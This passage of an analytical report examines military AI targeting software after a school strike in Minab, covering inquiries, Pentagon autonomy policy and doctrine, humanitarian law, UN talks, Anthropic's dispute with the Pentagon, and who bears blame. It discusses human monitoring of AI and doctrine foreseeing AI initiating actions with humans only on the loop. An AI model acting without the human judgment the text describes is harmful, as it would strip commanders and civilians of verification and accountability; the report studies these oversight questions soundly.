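However, the two mistakes differ in ways that affect the remedy. At Kunduz, the crew was searching for its target at night, during a battle, and attacked the wrong building. At Minab, the missiles hit a site that was on the target list, so better navigation or a clearer view from a cockpit would not have helped. The pressure also differed, because the Kunduz crew believed it was supporting troops on the ground, while the planners of the Iran campaign were preparing an attack their own government had chosen to begin. Outdated records also endanger every site that analysts have not rechecked, whereas a crew's confusion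 usually endangers one place at a time.

### The inquiries

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and a preliminary review had reached the same conclusion by early March. On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the investigation as in its final stages. President Trump told Fox News in July that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. By September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

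The Pentagon also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had been asked to join only an initial, more superficial review, according to the CNN text in Egypt Independent. This is a serious gap because the preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to the DIA's own outdated coding of the target, according to Just Security.

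A fuller review while the bombing continued might have found other records with the same fault. Foreign Policy In Focus points out that no public rule requires American forces to slow down after grave civilian harm. Such a rule could be narrow. For example, it could have required commanders to suspend strikes on buildings with outdated records but allowed them to keep attacking missile launchers.

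In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on the same day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the White House dismissed the findings and that a spokeswoman said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

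The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that an attack with precise missiles can still be legally "indiscriminate" if it is insufficiently directed at a military objective. The mission's finding on verification fits the public evidence well, since anyone with recent pictures or an internet connection could have found the school. Its claim that the fault went beyond negligence is harder to assess, because that depends partly on what commanders understood when they set the alerts aside.

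### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, looking for facts that would disqualify it and inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures on how many of those were real mistakes or how many mistakes the functions missed.

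Using software to challenge a target is safer than using it to propose one, because a false alarm mainly causes delay. The new functions also address the kind of failure that occurred at Minab, because they compare old labels with recent pictures, maps and websites, which is slow work that people skip when hurried. The functions would strengthen an analyst's judgment if each warning linked to the picture or web page that prompted it.

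But they also leave part of the checking to the machine. Before the strike, some staff wrongly assumed that Maven would flag stale records. Now that it sometimes does, they have a better reason to assume that a target without a warning is sound. In a hypothetical list with 20 wrong records, careful reviewers working alone would find 12 and miss eight. If the tool finds 15 and the reviewers check the rest just as carefully, they find three of the other five and miss two. If they stop checking records that have no warning, five get through, which is still fewer than eight. But if the tool finds only ten, perhaps because it has little information about the country, and the reviewers stop checking the rest, ten get through, two more than if they had worked without the tool.

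The tools can also search only the data the Pentagon connects to them. If the 2019 note is still in an unlinked system, the tools may miss the next note like it. The Pentagon could test this by running them on the February target list, using only information available the day before the attack, to see whether they flag the school. Even a correct warning would have gone to commanders who, according to CNN, had already ignored others. The tools will therefore make little difference unless someone has to respond to a warning before the strike can go ahead.

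## Who has the authority to decide, and who answers for the decision?

A warning in Maven can stop a strike only if someone with decision authority must respond to it. Decision authority is the formal power to approve, refuse or stop a strike, and in American forces it belongs to commanders and the officers they delegate it to. But planners, data staff and software companies make many of the choices behind a strike long before a commander sees it, and few rules cover those choices. After a wrongful strike, it is easier to hold a state legally responsible than to hold any one person responsible, especially when nobody meant to hit the wrong target.

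### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

American officials have explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, because the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. People can exercise that judgment before the moment of firing, as when a ship's captain decides when to switch on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The directive therefore doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, but it does require senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them.

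Decision support software largely falls outside the directive because it isn't a weapon. Maven can propose the warehouse as a target, rank it third and suggest two bombs even if no senior official has reviewed whether the officer who approves the strike can judge it.

The boundary is less clear when software and weapon are closely connected. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and these may include software that finds and ranks potential targets. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that link decision support software to fire control, so that the software automatically cues a weapon for its user. A closer link strengthens the case for reviewing the software and the weapon it cues as a single weapon.

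### The doctrine of April 2026

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that a person initiates actions in current systems. They foresee a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. They add that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

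Under the same doctrine, forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The Joint Chiefs also call for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but the doctrine does not include them.

The warning about over-reliance covers only part of the problem, because the artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" was responsible for the human oversight and still relied on the software.

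When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions." The Pentagon decides which decisions count as critical. The official's statement is consistent with the doctrine because it describes present practice, while the Joint Chiefs were describing a possible future.

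### The memorandum and the new command

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Weaver (2026) was probably describing the same order in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, which reported on 8 June that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The deadline would have passed in September, and no revised directive appears to have become public since. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the policy without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

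Any revision will have to settle what the policy covers. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If the Pentagon keeps a definition based on who selects and engages the target, decision-support systems will stay outside the policy as long as an officer clicks "approve".

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered work on drones under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command should reach an initial level of readiness by 1 October 2027. A command of this kind needs legislation,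 although the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. Neither the mission nor the published deadlines change who may approve a strike, but the command could affect human judgment indirectly. Whoever buys the drones also chooses how much they can do without an operator, and wartime commanders have to use the drones they have.

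### The duty to verify

International humanitarian law applies more directly to decision support than American weapons policy does, because it binds the people who attack, whatever tools they use. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty part of customary law, which binds every state.

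The wording covers others besides the commander, since a targeting officer who develops the warehouse as a target is also planning the attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations. The law sets no minimum time or number of sources.

Checking a machine's output may satisfy the duty, depending on what the check involves. Blanchard and Bruun find broad agreement that the law allows people to rely on automated tools for parts of these judgments, within limits. People must still be able to reasonably foresee and control the effects of the weapons they use.

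If the software labels a warehouse a depot, an officer who only reads the label before approving it knows only what the software concluded. Opening the database entry behind the label lets the officer check whether the software read the entry correctly. To learn more about the building itself, the officer must examine a new photograph or ask an analyst who has watched the town. If the attack is days away, that last check is almost certainly feasible, so the law requires it. If the target is a missile launcher preparing to fire, there may be time only to read the label and glance at the video, and acting on them could be lawful.

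If the software identifies 99% of depots correctly in thorough tests, relying on it is more reasonable, provided that the tests took place in similar terrain. But an officer still has a duty to do everything feasible for the particular attack, and the software's average accuracy doesn't excuse an officer who could have looked at a photograph in two minutes.

Commanders also influence what is feasible, because they set the pace and the number of staff. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. On that view, the duty to verify begins well before any particular target comes up for approval. A headquarters that lets old records onto its strike lists, as happened with Minab, may have failed in that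 duty before the approving officer starts work.

### Control or judgment?

Campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 popularized from 2013. It has no agreed definition, but most versions require the user to understand the weapon, foresee what it will do in a particular place and be able to intervene in time. The American standard of "appropriate" judgment is looser, since the decision to launch the weapon can alone satisfy it.

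For decision support, "judgment" is a more useful word than "control". An officer who receives a warehouse on a target list has complete control over the weapon, because nothing fires without approval, but may have no basis for judging the target. A rule requiring only control would allow this. The U.S. standard of judgment therefore suits decision support quite well, but the United States applies it mainly to weapons.

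The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. It has also argued that decision support should inform commanders' legal judgments but never replace them.

The political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 covers military AI in general, so its commitments extend to decision support. Governments that endorse it agree, among other things, that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses and that personnel should be able to audit the systems. These commitments are useful for targeting, but the declaration isn't legally binding and creates no body to check whether governments keep them.

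Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in identifying, selecting and attacking targets. In mid-2026, officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove humans from the process when necessary, because adversaries would not accept the same limits. He saw no conflict with existing policy, according to the Greek site ot.gr, which relays the interview. He may be right, since "context-appropriate", like "appropriate", can be interpreted broadly.

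Another minister, Luke Pollard, later told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on the use of force, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticizes the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to show whether a change in human involvement had made strikes more or less dangerous to civilians.

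### The UN talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. A group of government experts has discussed the issue there for more than a decade. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations at the convention's review conference in November.

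The conference agreed to a weaker measure, which gives the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn, who runs an international law group, describing it as "pushing the can down the road".

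The talks failed to produce a ban in large part because the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). In a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in October.

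Even a strong treaty might not affect decision-support systems such as Maven or Lavender, because the experts' mandate covers weapons that act by themselves. Blanchard and Bruun see three options for these systems: add them to the existing talks, start a separate process, or take no special approach. Adding them to the talks would use expertise that diplomats already have but give governments more to disagree about. A separate process could take another decade. Taking no special approach would leave existing law in force, including the duty to verify, but let each army decide what that duty means for its own software.

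### Who makes the choices?

Blanchard and Bruun use the term "control architecture" for the technical and organizational arrangements that determine who can authorize the use of a system, when, and with how much automation. On paper, these arrangements usually lead up to a commander. In practice, at least four groups make choices that affect which buildings a force strikes:

| Who | What they choose | When | What they often don't know |
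|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Thresholds, limits on civilian deaths, required checks, number of targets | Days or weeks before a strike | The facts about most individual targets |
| Staff who maintain data | How to label a building, and when to check it again | Sometimes years before | Who will later use the record, and for what |
| Companies | Training data, default ranking, what the first screen shows | When they build or update the software | The war, the town and the target |
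| Operators | Whether to accept, reject or nominate | Minutes or seconds before | What the earlier choices were, and what the list left out |

The people who act earliest in the targeting process affect the most targets and know the least about each. Those who know most about a particular strike usually have the least power over the system that proposed it. In Gaza, an officer who lowered Lavender's threshold could add more names to the list in a moment than a reviewer could examine in a week.

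Company defaults are the easiest of these choices to overlook. Suppose a software update hides every building with a score below 50 unless the user changes a setting. If nobody at headquarters notices, the company's engineers have decided which buildings analysts will consider, although no officer delegated that decision to them. They may have done it only to make the map easier to read. Blanchard and Bruun point out that decision-support software is supposed to simplify the battlefield, so some of its risks come from design choices of this kind even when nothing malfunctions.

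A commander can take this authority back by explicitly approving the settings, but only if the company discloses them in terms an officer can understand. Otherwise, the commander is formally responsible for choices that nobody at headquarters knew about.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most suppliers affect targeting through the details of their products, but Anthropic openly claimed a say in it. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and in September 2025 insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic says in a court filing that it agreed to drop all but two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

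The Pentagon rejected those two limits. In March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepts that the military, not private firms, makes operational decisions, and says his exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered lawful and necessary.

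Two courts have reached different results, under different laws, on whether Anthropic can be designated a supply chain risk. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside a designation made under a law that defines such a risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge found that a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith did not fit that definition. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. It ruled by two to one that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

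On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. It argues that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, and that the designation was retaliation for its public statements on AI safety. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, which apparently remains undecided.

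The Pentagon has a serious argument about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and a president can remove a commander, but neither can remove the head of a private company. A commander also cannot plan an operation around software that may refuse a task halfway through. Anthropic can reply that it knows better than its customers where its model fails, that it stated its limits before the operation, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from a competitor. The dispute is partly about whether changing suppliers was enough, because the Pentagon also wanted Claude out of its contractors' defence work, where the same restrictions could affect military systems.

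The dispute matters less for decision support than it might seem to. Neither limit Anthropic kept would have prevented Claude from suggesting and ranking targets in Iran while a person approved each strike. The company claimed a say over one category of use, but not over whether to strike any particular building. Its choices about how Claude summarizes an intelligence report, or how confidently Claude states a conclusion, probably affected what officers believed about a target more than the limits did, and neither side has gone to court over those choices.

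### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator gets blamed for an accident involving an automated system, even if the operator had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organizations behind it.

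One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when a valve received the signal to close. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Many people blamed the operators, although the designers had given them no direct indication of the valve's position.

The approving officer in a targeting staff could end up in the same position. If the warehouse turns out to hold grain, investigators will find the officer's name beside the approval, but they may find no name beside the decision to display scores without reasons or to allow three minutes for each target. A "vetted" mark may also work like the light at Three Mile Island, because it shows only that someone completed a step, even if no one examined the building.

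Elish's idea is a warning about misplaced blame, but it doesn't excuse every operator. An officer who had an hour to review three recent photographs and looked at none of them deserves much of the blame. The four tests help to separate such officers from those in a crumple zone, who had no evidence, reasons, time or freedom to refuse.

Many military lawyers would reply that legal responsibility already extends beyond the operator. Commanders answer for their own orders, including an order to accept a low threshold. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

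Commanders are easier to hold responsible for deliberate choices than for mistakes. If a commander lowers a threshold after seeing test results that show half the matches are wrong, prosecutors can identify a decision, a person and what that person knew. But command responsibility for a crime requires a subordinate to have committed one, and war crimes generally require intent, although some courts have accepted recklessness. If a clerk left an old label in place, an analyst trusted it and an officer approved the strike in good faith, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The clerk may also work outside the commander's control, and the engineers who wrote the software almost certainly do.

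Strikes that predate the current AI systems show how responsibility has been assigned for mistakes. After the Belgrade bombing, the tribunal's committee advised against holding the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency's officials had given them wrong information. The CIA, which had proposed the target, dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the American military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but charged nobody with a crime. It disciplined nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

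Elish's theory fits the CIA's dismissal of a single officer fairly well, but it does not fit Kunduz, where those disciplined included a general, or Kabul, where no one was disciplined. Scapegoating may be less common than cases where so many people contributed to the mistake that no individual's share seems large enough to punish. Decision-support systems could worsen this problem by adding contributors, such as engineers and the people who label training images.

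A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a program made the mistake, and owes reparation if it broke the law. Victims often have no court where they can enforce that obligation. Suing the supplier is also difficult in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from many claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. Because the last condition covers only known dangers, it gives companies a reason to avoid looking for new ones, even as it encourages them to tell the Pentagon about those they have found.

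### Redesigning oversight

One remedy is to record the early choices as carefully as the final approval. Each threshold, default setting and database label would carry the name of the person who approved it and the date of its next review. Investigators could then trace a mistake to its origin. War on the Rocks makes a related case for auditable systems, because armed forces learn from reconstructing their errors. The review of the 2021 Kabul strike established what analysts saw and assumed, but nobody could do the same for a software-generated nomination if the software's reasoning can't be traced.

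Keeping records takes staff time and can make people defensive. An analyst whose name will appear on a label may mark every building "uncertain", which gives the next person no useful information. Armed forces will probably also keep the records secret, so outsiders would benefit only if an independent inspector or a court could see them.

The Pentagon could also extend the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 to targeting software. Officials would have to assess whether the people who approve strikes can judge them at the planned pace, and they could require a trial with real staff before the system is used in war. But companies update software far more often than they redesign a missile. If every update needed a review, users might wait months for a fix for a known fault. A workable rule might require review only for changes that affect which targets the software shows, how it ranks them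 or what evidence the user sees.

War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "red team", a group whose task is to find faults in a plan. The software would challenge each proposed strike on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the staff was still preparing it. This goes further than Maven's new checks for disqualifying facts because it could also flag how a strike would affect an ally or a town whose people supply intelligence.

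The extra work for staff depends heavily on the number of false alarms. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and the red team flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the rest. The staff gets 114 warnings, of which 16 are correct. If each takes half an hour to resolve, 20 reviewers need just under three hours each, which is a short delay before a planned attack. But reviewers who find that six out of seven warnings are wrong may soon start dismissing them, as commanders reportedly did with the alerts about old Iranian records. Requiring a second officer to sign each dismissal would make warnings harder to dismiss but would add to the delay.

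War on the Rocks acknowledges that a red team questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. But the article predicts that better oversight will involve more trust in the technology than governments are comfortable with now. Extending that trust is risky until someone has tested such a red team on past mistakes.

The article also calls for allies to agree which judgments must stay human, and British doctrine already separates two of them. A legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. War on the Rocks gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is responsible for many deaths and is now exploring a ceasefire through a secret channel. Killing him may be lawful but would probably end the talks. Software can list the consequences, but someone has to decide how much a chance of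 peace is worth and answer for that choice.

Reserving such questions for people would slow some strikes and let some targets escape. Allies would also have to agree on the list. Carns expects enemies to ignore any limits, and a government that shares this view may refuse to sign or insist on exceptions for emergencies. An agreement that reserved only the final approval for people would change very little, because people already give that approval.
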